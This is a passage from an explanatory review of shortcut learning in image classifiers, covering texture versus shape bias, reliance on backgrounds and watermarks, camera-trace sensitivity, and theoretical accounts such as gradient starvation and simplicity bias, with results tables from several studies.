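- The textures contain more than texture. They bring colour with them, and also pieces of contour. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues had used photographs of many similar items side by side, so the "bottle" texture was a picture of many bottles.
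- The texture fills the background as well as the object. A convolutional network pools evidence from the whole image, so the texture category gets more of it.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have steered them towards shape.

Instead, they weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people took part, choosing from written category names instead of icons, and no one saw two versions of the same photograph.

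The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. The "modern" ResNet-50 has the same design as the standard one but was trained with a newer procedure. ViT is a transformer, a design based on attention, and CLIP ViT is a transformer trained to match images with captions.

| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
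| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the researchers smoothed the texture, and almost three quarters when they shuffled the small pieces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. With the newer training procedure, ResNet-50 retained more than twice as much accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle, which is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' view that training matters a great deal. Training isn't the only factor, since EfficientNet, another convolutional network of similar size, remained very sensitive to the shuffle. CLIP ViT's results were the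 closest to people's.

The features that models relied on also varied with the kind of image. The researchers trained ResNet-50 on five collections each of everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite images. Losing shape harmed performance most on everyday photographs. The medical classifiers depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have none. The classifiers for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, which is reasonable because a ploughed field or a housing estate has no typical outline. Texture is part of what those labels mean, so relying on it need not be a shortcut.

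The comparison between texture and local shape is uneven because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. A network that depended equally on both cues would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffle than from the smoothing. The results show that ResNet-50 can do well with much less texture, but not which cue it depends on more.

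### Why the two tests can disagree

A conflict test shows only which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, while a suppression test shows only whether the remaining cues are enough for it to recognise the object. The same network can therefore appear to rely on shape in one test and on texture in the other.

A network can choose texture over shape whenever the two conflict and still not need texture to recognise an object. Suppose a network adds up evidence. In a photograph of a cat, the fur contributes 3 points to "cat" and the outline contributes 2, and no wrong label gets more than 1. If an experimenter removes the fur pattern, "cat" still wins by 2 points to 1. If the experimenter removes the outline instead, "cat" wins by 3 to 1. But if the experimenter fills the cat's outline with elephant skin, which contributes 3 points to "elephant", then "elephant" wins by 3 to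 2. The network will choose the texture label on every image of this kind, which gives it a shape bias of 0%.

If wrong labels can reach 2.5 points instead of 1, the outline's 2 points are no longer enough, and the network fails whenever the fur pattern is missing. Its shape bias is still 0%, so shape bias cannot be used to tell the two networks apart, although only the second depends on texture.

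ResNet-50 resembles the first network more than the second. With standard training, it followed texture in about 80% of the conflicts that it decided by either texture or shape, yet it kept about 80% of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues smoothed the texture. This may be because the network contains shape information that its answers do not reflect, which Hermann and colleagues found using linear classifiers. Burgert and colleagues are right that preferring texture in conflicts does not prove dependence on it, but their title overstates their results because they did not repeat the conflict test with better images.

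The two groups also define texture and shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues allow a texture to contain small shapes, as long as these repeat. A filter that keeps strong edges will leave many of these shapes intact, and Burgert and colleagues count what remains after filtering as local shape. They may therefore count as local shape much of what Geirhos and colleagues call texture.

### Adding shading and shadows

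Cutler, Baumel and colleagues, including Baker, made better conflict images for *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) by starting from computer models of objects instead of photographs. A filled silhouette is flat, so it lacks the shading and shadows that reveal an object's form inside its outline. With computer models, the researchers could replace the texture and keep the shading. They rendered 100 objects from ten categories at 12 angles and covered each view with 100 textures, producing 120,000 shaded images. They also made a second set of 120,000 that was identical except that it had no shading.

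They tested three versions of ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT and Swin. On the flat images, the networks named the shape 35% of the time and the texture 27% of the time, on average. Shading raised shape answers to 46% and lowered texture answers to 19%. Average shape bias rose from 56% to 70%. Only Swin favoured texture on the flat images, and no network did on the shaded ones.

The ResNet-50 with standard training had a shape bias of 56% without shading and 69% with it, compared with 22% in the original cue-conflict experiment. Much of the texture bias therefore seems to depend on the test images. Cutler and colleagues kept the background black, so the texture could not gain extra influence by filling the whole image. They also used fewer and different categories, which may explain some of the change.

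People were still far better than the networks at recognising shapes. The 125 students tested named the shape correctly in 87% of flat images and 92% of shaded ones. They answered by pressing keys, so icons could not have influenced them. When asked for the texture of flat images, they were right only 56% of the time. Only the students were asked for a particular cue, but that cannot explain the gap, because no network would have matched their shape accuracy even if all its texture answers had counted as shape answers.

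People and networks also seemed to use shading differently. Students correctly identified objects seen from familiar angles 95% of the time, with or without shading. From unusual angles, such as behind, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. The networks gained more at familiar angles (12 percentage points) than at unusual ones (8 points). The researchers infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as one more surface pattern from their training photographs. This is plausible, although the students had little room to improve at familiar angles.

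Further training easily changed the networks' answers. At first, ViT named the shape of 62% of the shaded objects. After the researchers trained it to name shapes and ignore textures, it named at least 95%, even when they adjusted only its final layer, so the earlier layers must already have extracted useful shape information. But the test images showed the same 100 objects as the training images. ViT may have learned to recognise those particular objects, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would name the shapes of new ones.

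### Local shape and global shape

The two sides now agree that networks use local shape. Baker and colleagues inferred this from the silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised, Burgert and colleagues consider local shape the main cue, and Cutler and colleagues take the same view of shape-based classification in general. It is harder to determine whether networks also use the overall arrangement of an object's parts.

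Baker and colleagues found no sign that VGG-19 recognises objects by their overall shape. They put saw-toothed edges on six silhouettes that the network had recognised, which changed every short stretch of the outline but kept the overall shape. VGG-19 recognised none of the six, and its suggested labels often included curly-haired dogs such as poodles. People who saw the altered silhouettes for one second named 92% correctly. The network did much better when the researchers rearranged the parts of silhouettes and kept the edges smooth. It also failed on a bear drawn mostly with straight lines, for which its suggested labels included "warplane" and "studio couch". Six silhouettes and one network are too few to support a general claim, but the difference between the network and people was very large.

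When Burgert and colleagues shuffled photographs in a 3 × 3 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy. This doesn't show that the model hardly needs global shape, because people can use global shape and they kept 96.5%. A ninth of a photograph often contains a whole head or wheel, which is enough to identify the object.

Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a much broader comparison in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they tested people and more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods on altered versions of 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were plain black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur. A third kind filled the picture with many small objects, which kept their inner detail but destroyed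 the usual outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions. When only the overall silhouette could identify the object, the networks consistently did worse than people. Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle* mentions altered pictures that AI took for crossword puzzles, errors that resemble VGG-19's envelopes.

The low scores on silhouettes could be partly due to the networks having been trained on photographs, which makes silhouettes unfamiliar to them. The weakness is not limited to old convolutional designs such as VGG-19, because it appears across many different networks.

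Fragmented outlines test global shape more strictly, because a viewer has to join the pieces to see the object. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (2026), Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, describe an experiment of this kind with 50 people and 1,038 networks. The objects came from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels, and participants first saw them as highly fragmented black-and-white images. Cutler and colleagues cite an earlier paper from this group as evidence that the amount of training data strongly affects how well networks join contours.

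Their own results are compatible with that. ViT, which had trained on about 300 times as many images as Swin, had the strongest shape bias of their five networks, and Swin had the weakest. But ViT can relate distant parts of an image from its first layer onwards, whereas Swin compares only nearby regions, so the difference in shape bias could be due to data, design or both. Networks trained only on ImageNet appear to rely heavily on local shape and little on global shape. Networks trained on far more data may use global shape to some extent, but none of those that Kato, He and colleagues tested used cues as people do.

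## How much do background, watermarks and camera traces decide?

Besides an object's texture and shape, photographs contain cues that are not part of the object, such as the background, text printed over the picture, and faint traces left by the camera and processing software. A model that gives these cues too much weight can misidentify an object in plain view.

### Separating objects from their backgrounds

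Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a test called ImageNet-9 to measure how much classifiers depend on backgrounds. They merged 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, insect and musical instrument. They then used a program called GrabCut to outline the object in each image so that they could swap its background.

Two of the altered versions matter most. One puts each object on a background from another image of the same class, such as a dog on the background of a different dog photograph. The other uses a background from a randomly chosen class. Because both versions are composites, the difference in accuracy between them isolates the effect of the background's class. The table shows results for three networks trained on all of ImageNet.

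| Network | Original images | Same-class background | Random-class background | Difference between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 Small | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 points |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 points |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |

ResNet-50 loses 20 points of accuracy when an image's background is replaced with a random one. It loses 14 points even when the new background comes from the right class, probably in large part because of the cutting and pasting, so the random backgrounds don't account for the whole 20-point drop.

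Networks trained only on the nine broad classes depended more on backgrounds, with differences of 13 to 22 points. Xiao and colleagues tested two possible reasons. One was that telling similar animals apart might force a network to look at the animal, but training on 144 classes instead of nine reduced the difference by only 2.3 points. The other was the number of training images. Adding more had no noticeable effect, so the researchers left the question open.

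Backgrounds alone also contain a good deal of information about an object's class. Networks trained on images with the object removed classified correctly 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy came from the size of the patch that covered the object. A network trained only on objects against black still scored about 23% on these images.

The paper's most quoted result, that 87.5% of objects could be misclassified because of their background, is a worst case. Xiao and colleagues tried many backgrounds with each object and counted the object if at least one of them made the network name the background's class instead. The most effective insect background did this for only 52% of the objects that were not insects.

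More recent classifiers still lose accuracy on unhelpful backgrounds. Karl Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of animals and vehicles onto eight kinds of background. He used twenty ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest pairing of objects with backgrounds, then tested a separate group of classifiers on that pairing in new photographs. From this second group, Li kept only the 14 whose accuracy hardly changed when he pasted objects back into their own surroundings. Their average accuracy was 50.3% on random pairings, 43.7% on the hardest pairing and 57.7% on the easiest. The classifiers weakest on ImageNet tended to lose the most accuracy.

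These averages combine very different results for different objects. In the first group of classifiers, a building behind an aeroplane lowered accuracy by 51 points compared with plain grey, while clouds lowered it by only 4. No background changed accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points. Two combinations, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, caused much of the overall drop. Without those objects and backgrounds, the hardest pairing lowered accuracy by only 3 points.

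An unfamiliar combination is probably not the whole explanation. In the collection Li drew on, 37% of the aeroplane photographs also show a building, whereas only 2% of the truck photographs show the sea. A building may clutter the background and make an aeroplane harder to pick out.

*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) separates these effects better because it includes a control. Across 23,176 composite pictures of birds, it compares moving a bird from land to water, or the reverse, with a control that moves the bird to a different scene of the same type. In three models trained to match images with text, changing the type of background shifted the lead of the model's original answer 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as the control did. The type of background therefore matters, but a new scene of the same type still produced more than half as large a shift.

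### When is background legitimate evidence?

*Artificial Intelligence Takes Shortcuts Too* (2025), an article for young readers, gives a simple example of the background determining the label even though the animals were clearly visible. A popular image-description website labelled a horse and a camel together in a desert as two camels, and a similar pair near greenery as two horses.

If the picture had been blurred, there would have been a reason to rely on the background, as there was for the birdwatcher looking at a distant blur on a lake. How much weight the background deserves can be calculated simply.

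In the cow and camel training set described earlier, 95% of the cows but only 5% of the camels stood on grass, so grass favours "cow" by 19 to 1. If an animal's appearance does not depend on where it stands, an ideal observer multiplies the two sets of odds:

odds of cow to camel = odds from the background × odds from the animal

If grass favours "cow" by 19 to 1 and a blurred shape favours "camel" by 3 to 1, the combined odds are 19 × 1/3, or about 6 to 1 in favour of "cow". The observer is right to answer "cow", although that answer will sometimes be wrong. If the animal is in sharp focus and its shape favours "camel" by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds favour "camel" by about 53 to 1, so a model that still answers "cow" is giving the grass too much weight.

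The background odds also have to match the place where the model is used. In a zoo that keeps both animals on grass, these odds are 1 to 1, and the blurred shape is probably a camel. A model that still counts grass as 19 to 1 evidence for "cow" is relying on a correlation that doesn't hold there.

Ignoring the background completely can also reduce accuracy. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on images with random backgrounds, its accuracy barely changed from one kind of background to another, but it did worse than an ordinary network on unaltered images. They estimate that an ordinary network needs the background for about 35% of images, which it classifies correctly only when the original background is present. That figure is probably too high, since some of the failures must come from pasting objects onto new backgrounds.

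Whether the background is relevant also depends on the task. Bell and Wang criticise the common assumption that only the foreground is relevant, using an ImageNet photograph of a person holding up a fish. The photograph is labelled "tench", the name of the fish, and the person counts as background because ImageNet has no class for anglers, though it has one for scuba divers. Anyone asked to describe the photograph would probably mention the person first.

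Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those that arise through data collection. Ducks spend time on water, so water can be useful evidence even where a developer would rather the model ignored it. But if only the duck pictures in a dataset carry a photographer's signature, that correlation will probably be absent from the next dataset.

### The carton watermark

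The source tag on the horse photographs was a mark of this second kind. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found a similar mark in ImageNet. Many training images of cartons (cardboard boxes) have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the carton images in the standard test set have one. ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of those cartons, compared with 76% of images across all classes.

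To test whether models used the watermark, the researchers made ImageNet-W, a copy of the test set with a transparent watermark in the centre of every image. The watermark is the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times. Because this text differs from the watermarks in the training images, a model that responds to it is responding to the presence of such characters rather than to a particular company name.

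The table shows how accuracy changed for some of the models. MAE first learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and SWAG first trained on photographs from Instagram.

| Model | First trained on | Accuracy without watermark | Change, all classes | Change, cartons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 points | +40 points |
| ViT, base size | ImageNet | 75.9% | −8.7 points | +34 points |
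| MAE, huge size | ImageNet | 86.9% | −3.5 points | +30 points |
| SWAG, huge size | 3.6 billion images | 88.5% | −3.1 points | +18 points |
| CLIP, huge size | LAION-2B | 77.9% | −3.6 points | +16 points |

Across all the models in the comparison, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points, while accuracy on cartons rose by 26.7 points. The rise is clearer evidence of a shortcut than the fall, because a watermark can lower accuracy just by covering part of the object, but covering part of a carton should not make it easier to recognise.

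The watermark hardly lowered MAE's overall accuracy but made it much better at recognising cartons, so the two figures need separate attention. The results suggest that MAE still uses the characters as evidence for "carton", but that they seldom outweigh a clear view of something else. The characters misled ResNet-50 far more often.

Added text can also affect classes other than "carton". In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added random strings of Chinese, Latin or Hindi characters, or digits, to 998 images and tested 20 networks. For each class, they measured how well a network's score for that class separated the marked copies from the unmarked ones. Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits mainly affected classes that naturally involve text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Chinese characters had a stronger effect, including on classes with no obvious connection to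 writing, such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe".

In one network, GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to Chinese characters, so checking only for images wrongly labelled "carton" would miss much of the effect. A watermark would not necessarily make the network choose any of those 285 labels, because a class's score can rise without becoming the highest.

### Traces of cameras and software

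People can see a watermark if they look for one, but most traces of image processing are too faint to notice. Saving a photograph as a JPEG discards fine detail in a regular pattern, and resizing or sharpening it leaves other patterns. Cameras differ in their lenses, sensors and built-in software.

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for these patterns in 47 encoders. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, which other programs can use to classify the image or find similar ones. The researchers processed ImageNet images with randomly chosen settings, passed them through each encoder without changing the encoder, and trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from the features. Because the settings were random, the classifier could not infer them from the content of the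 image.

Testing for camera information was harder because content and camera settings often go together. Bird photographers, for example, tend to use long lenses. The researchers used Flickr photographs whose files recorded the camera and its settings, and covered the central 95% of each image to hide the subject. They also made sure that no photographer had pictures in both the training and test sets.

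Vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with captions, generally carried the most information. Some identified the level of JPEG compression more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing among six levels. With 95% of the image covered, all of these models identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and a few more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. ConvNeXt, a convolutional design trained on ImageNet labels, also carried strong traces. Self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels or captions, generally carried the least information about processing, although the gap was smaller for camera settings.

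A camera trace in an encoder's features is harmless if it never affects the encoder's answers. To test this, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera. Each encoder was given one photograph of a pair and had to pick out the other from a larger set by similarity. Every encoder did worse when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. Some that were otherwise almost perfect fell below 85%. The largest differences were again among the vision-language models.

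In the follow-up *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigate where this sensitivity comes from. They suspected that camera and processing settings correlate with what training images show. In about 40 million captioned images from the web collection Re-LAION-2B, football pictures tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of building plots, and exposure times differed between pictures of birds and pictures of kitchens.

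They created an artificial correlation to test whether such correlations cause the sensitivity. They defined 22 JPEG settings and randomly assigned one to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each training image received its class's setting with probability p, and a random setting otherwise. At p = 0%, the setting gave no information about the label. At p = 100%, it narrowed the choice to about 45 classes, so the network still needed other cues to find the right one.

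As p increased, a ResNet-50 trained on these images carried more information about compression and relied on it more. At high values of p, its accuracy fell clearly on ordinary test images but rose on test images compressed in the same pattern as the training images. An in-distribution test would therefore have made the network that relied on compression look better.

The network also became better at identifying resizing, camera manufacturer and lens aperture, although the researchers had not linked any of these to the labels. It had apparently learned to use faint pixel patterns in general. All the networks they examined picked up the traces in their early layers. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost some of this information in its later layers, whereas one trained with a strong correlation between traces and labels developed it further.

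Stojnić and colleagues found a similar effect with real camera settings. They used CLIP's method to train encoders on three sets of 6.4 million web images, chosen so that the link between camera settings and caption topics was typical, stronger than usual or weaker than usual. The stronger link consistently made the encoders more likely to confuse images because of the camera, and the weaker link tended to reduce this confusion.

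The artificial correlations between JPEG settings and labels were much stronger than the natural one in ImageNet. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the natural correlation is 0.047, while the artificial one was about 0.1 at p = 10% and 0.8 at p = 80%. Weak artificial correlations caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. The experiment shows that such a correlation can become a shortcut, but it doesn't show that compression often changes an ImageNet classifier's answers.

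A model's sensitivity to camera and processing traces depends on how its training images are altered, as well as on correlations in the data. Adding colour changes, blur and greyscale conversion to the training of an ordinary ResNet-50 roughly halved its sensitivity to compression, resizing and camera type, and lowered its accuracy by about one point. Self-supervised encoders usually train with strong alterations like these, while vision-language models often do not, which may explain much of the difference in their sensitivity.

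As with backgrounds, whether these traces are legitimate evidence depends on the task. Stojnić and colleagues found that networks trained with strong compression correlations were better at distinguishing AI-generated images from photographs, which requires detecting faint pixel patterns.

### Which cues can an auditor find?

Researchers have measured all three kinds of cue in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, although with different tests and separately trained networks.

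| Cue | Effect on ResNet-50 | Visible to a person? | Presence in web-scale data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 6.0 points lower with a random-class background than with a same-class one | Yes | Almost every photograph |
| Chinese watermark | 26.7 points lower with the watermark on every image | Yes | Found in LAION's carton images, but not counted |
| Camera type | 3.5 points lower when wrong candidates share the camera type | Usually not | Every photograph |

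The watermark has the largest effect in the table, but ImageNet-W puts one on every image. Most photographs have no watermark, so watermarks probably cause fewer errors in ordinary use than backgrounds do. The figure for cameras comes from matching pairs of photographs, not from naming objects, so it is only a rough guide to how often a classifier would make mistakes.

Backgrounds are the easiest of the three to audit because they are an obvious thing to test and easy to swap. A watermark is easy to see in a single image, but an auditor has to notice that it keeps appearing with one label out of a thousand. The unusually low accuracy on cartons was a clue only because the test images happened to lack the watermark. If the training and test images had both contained it, the standard test would not have revealed the problem.

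Measuring the effect of camera traces requires a statistical test, but the information it needs is often missing. Only about 2% of the images in Re-LAION-2B still have a record of their camera settings. An auditor can test the effects of compression and resizing without such records by reprocessing the images, but cannot retake them with another camera.

Larger datasets do not necessarily remove these cues. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web collection used to train some versions of CLIP. They describe this as the first real example of a shortcut in training data with billions of images, and suggest the watermarks come from how carton factories publish pictures online. If so, collecting more images from the web would bring in more watermarked cartons.

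Images also contain several such cues at once. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a ResNet-50 trained on bird pictures in which the background and a watermark both usually matched the label. The model relied on both cues, but more on the background. The background matched the label 95% of the time and the watermark 90%, so the result does not show that backgrounds are generally the stronger cue.

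Testing cues one at a time can seriously underestimate how much a model depends on them together. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell city cars from country cars in composite pictures where the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the type of car 95% of the time. The network was 97.6% accurate on images with the same mix as the training set. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, by 11.2 when only the nearby object was, and by 69.2 when both were. With both misleading, accuracy was about 28%, well below the 50% that guessing would give. Correcting for one cue can also make a network rely more on the other.

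## Why does training favour shortcuts?

The training loss does not depend on which cue a network uses, so it cannot by itself explain why networks often rely on a background or a texture when the object would have worked as well. Part of the answer is predictivity, which is how reliably a cue indicates the correct label in the training data. In the cow and camel example, grass was more predictive than the animal itself, indicating the correct label 95% of the time rather than 90%. But networks also rely on cues that are less predictive than the alternative. To explain this, researchers look at availability, which is how easily a network can extract a cue from the image.

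### Separating predictivity from availability

In a photograph, nobody can raise the availability of a cue by a known amount. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, therefore built artificial data in which they controlled both properties. (Katherine Hermann also led the 2019 study of texture bias described earlier.) Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, a shortcut cue z_s and a core cue z_c:

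z_s = y · μ_s + noise

z_c = y · μ_c + noise

The sign of each number points to the label, and it is right more often when μ is larger. With noise of variance 1, a μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90% and a μ of 1.04 gives 85%. The network does not receive these two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers that mixes them:

x = α_s · z_s · w_s + α_c · z_c · w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions, and α is the amplification of each cue. Raising α_s makes the shortcut cue larger in the input but no more accurate, so it changes the cue's availability but not its predictivity. The researchers could also pass a cue through layers of random nonlinear functions, which makes it harder to recover.

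Even an ideal classifier gives some weight to a second, weaker cue if that cue adds information. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure only the excess:

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the ideal classifier

Reliance is calculated by testing the classifier on 900 points that cover all combinations of the two cues evenly. Suppose the classifier's answer matches the sign of the shortcut cue at 90% of the points and the sign of the core cue at 60%. On a scale where 50% agreement counts as 0 and 100% as 1, these figures become 0.8 and 0.2, so the reliance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the ideal classifier's reliance is −0.3, the shortcut bias is 0.6 − (−0.3) = 0.9.

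When the two cues were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut cue even when it was less predictive. For example, they showed a bias towards the shortcut cue when it was 85% predictive and the core cue 90%, but it was amplified 64 times as much. Linear models showed little bias. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias, and deeper networks were more biased.

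The same thing happened with pictures. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two cues, and trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on the drawings. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network favoured the circle's colour even when it was the less predictive cue. This may help explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

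To test this on more realistic images, they used waterbird composites like those described earlier, in which the bird matched the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings fell much further than an ideal classifier's would have. Accuracy recovered when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

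### Why one nonlinear layer matters

Hermann and colleagues explain the difference between linear and nonlinear networks by treating a very wide two-layer network as a kernel method, which predicts the label of a new example from its similarity to the training examples. The network's design determines how the method measures similarity. They then ask how slightly amplifying one of the cues would change the learned function.

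Under these assumptions, a linear network can learn only one pattern from this data. Amplifying a cue changes the strength of the output but not the pattern, so neither cue has a special influence. A network with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, learns a mixture of two patterns. Amplifying a cue changes the mixture, and the network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product α · μ.

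A shortcut cue with an amplification of 4 and a predictivity of 85% has a product of 4 × 1.04, or about 4.2. A core cue with an amplification of 1 and a predictivity of 90% has a product of 1.28, so the network relies more on the shortcut. When two cues have the same amplification, the more predictive one has the larger product.

The proof assumes that the examples of each class lie very close together, and it replaces the true measure of similarity with a simpler approximation. The difference between the two cues also appears only in the ninth derivative, so it is very small for small changes in amplification. The theorem therefore predicts the direction of the bias but not its size, and the experiments are better evidence of the size.

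### How an early cue starves the others

The kernel account describes what a network ends up with. Another explanation concerns the order in which it learns. Most classifiers train with a loss called cross-entropy. With two classes, the loss on one image is

ℓ = log(1 + e^(−m))

where m is the margin, a number that is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. The strength with which the image pushes the parameters is the slope of this curve:

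push = 1 − sigmoid(m) = 1 / (1 + e^m)

At the start of training, the margin is about 0 and the push is 0.5. Once an easy cue has raised the margin to 3, the push is only about 0.05, so the network learns little about any other cue from that image.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of 2,000 cows and camels, the animal's shape is always a correct guide but takes longer to learn than grass. The table shows the total push towards using shape.

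| Images | Push at the start | Push after the network has learned grass |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 on the usual background | 0.5 each, 950 in total | 0.05 each, 95 in total |
| 100 on the other background | 0.5 each, 50 in total | 0.95 each, 95 in total |
| All 2,000 | 1,000 | 190 |

In the last column, the margin is about 3 for the usual images and −3 for the others. Changing the weight on grass can no longer lower the loss, because the two groups push that weight in opposite directions with equal force. The push towards shape is less than a fifth of what it was at first, and half of it comes from just 100 images. A large network can fit those by memorising them. If every animal had stood on its usual background, the push towards shape would keep shrinking towards zero.

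This effect is called gradient starvation, a name from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first in the data lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified, very wide network when two features of unequal strength are coupled, meaning that learning one affects the other.

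It also describes a network with 500 hidden units trained to separate two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. After the researchers moved the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the classes, the network used the horizontal axis and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not change this.

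Starvation can help if the strongest cue is also reliable in the images a model is used on, because ignoring weaker cues can protect the model from overfitting.

### Simplicity bias

Starvation explains why a cue that a network learns early can keep out others, but not which cue comes first. A common answer is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to favour simple rules. Researchers first valued this bias as a reason why large networks generalise so well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can be extreme.

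One study measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it as well as possible. The boundary needs one piece if one class lies to the left and the other to the right, and six if the classes alternate in seven bands. When simple and complex cues were all perfectly predictive, networks used only the simplest. Even with 249 complex cues and one simple one, scrambling all the complex cues had no effect on the networks' answers.

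In a test with images, the researchers placed a handwritten digit above a small photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard networks, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and replacing the vehicle with a random one did not change their answers. They could have used the vehicles, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicles.

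In one experiment on artificial data, the simple cue predicted the correct label for only 95% of examples, while each complex cue predicted it for all of them. Small networks still relied entirely on the simple cue and scored about 95% on new examples. They scored between 98% and nearly 100% on the training examples, which is more than the simple cue could provide, so they must have memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning a better rule. When trained without the simple cue, the networks learned the complex cues and scored 100% on new examples, so the preference for a simple cue lowered accuracy here even on an in-distribution test.

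Cross-entropy cannot be the whole cause of this bias. Shah and colleagues prove a version of it for the hinge loss, and Hermann and colleagues found theirs in networks trained with squared error.

### Which cue wins when all are equally predictive?

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues borrowed their design from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to examine how readily people switch sorting rules. They made training sets in which several cues matched the label perfectly. For example, every picture in the first class might show a small red square, and every picture in the second a larger green ellipse. They then tested the networks on new combinations in which each cue indicated a different label.

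On pictures of simple shapes, three very different networks (fully connected, convolutional and transformer) relied almost entirely on colour. The results were much the same across ten random starts. When the researchers made colour uninformative, the networks relied on scale instead.

To test whether the preferred cues were also simpler, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to classify the same pictures by one cue at a time. They recorded the smallest network that could learn the training labels with less than 1% error.

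| Cue, in order of preference | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

The two rankings match. Scimeca and colleagues explain this using a result from information theory, that randomly chosen parameters are far more likely to produce a simple function than a complex one. Rules based on colour would then occupy much more of the parameter space that training searches. As evidence, they took networks that already relied on shape, scale or orientation, disturbed their parameters and resumed training on the set in which all cues agreed. With larger disturbances, these networks drifted towards colour, while networks that relied on colour continued to do so even after large disturbances.

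When ethnicity, gender and age were equally predictive in photographs of faces, networks tended to rely most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. This preference was weaker than the one for colour. None of the three cues fully explained the networks' perfect accuracy on pictures like those in training, so the networks had probably found at least one other, unlabelled cue. The ranking still matters in practice, because developers may have ethical or legal reasons to exclude a cue that is easy to learn.

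### Frequency shortcuts

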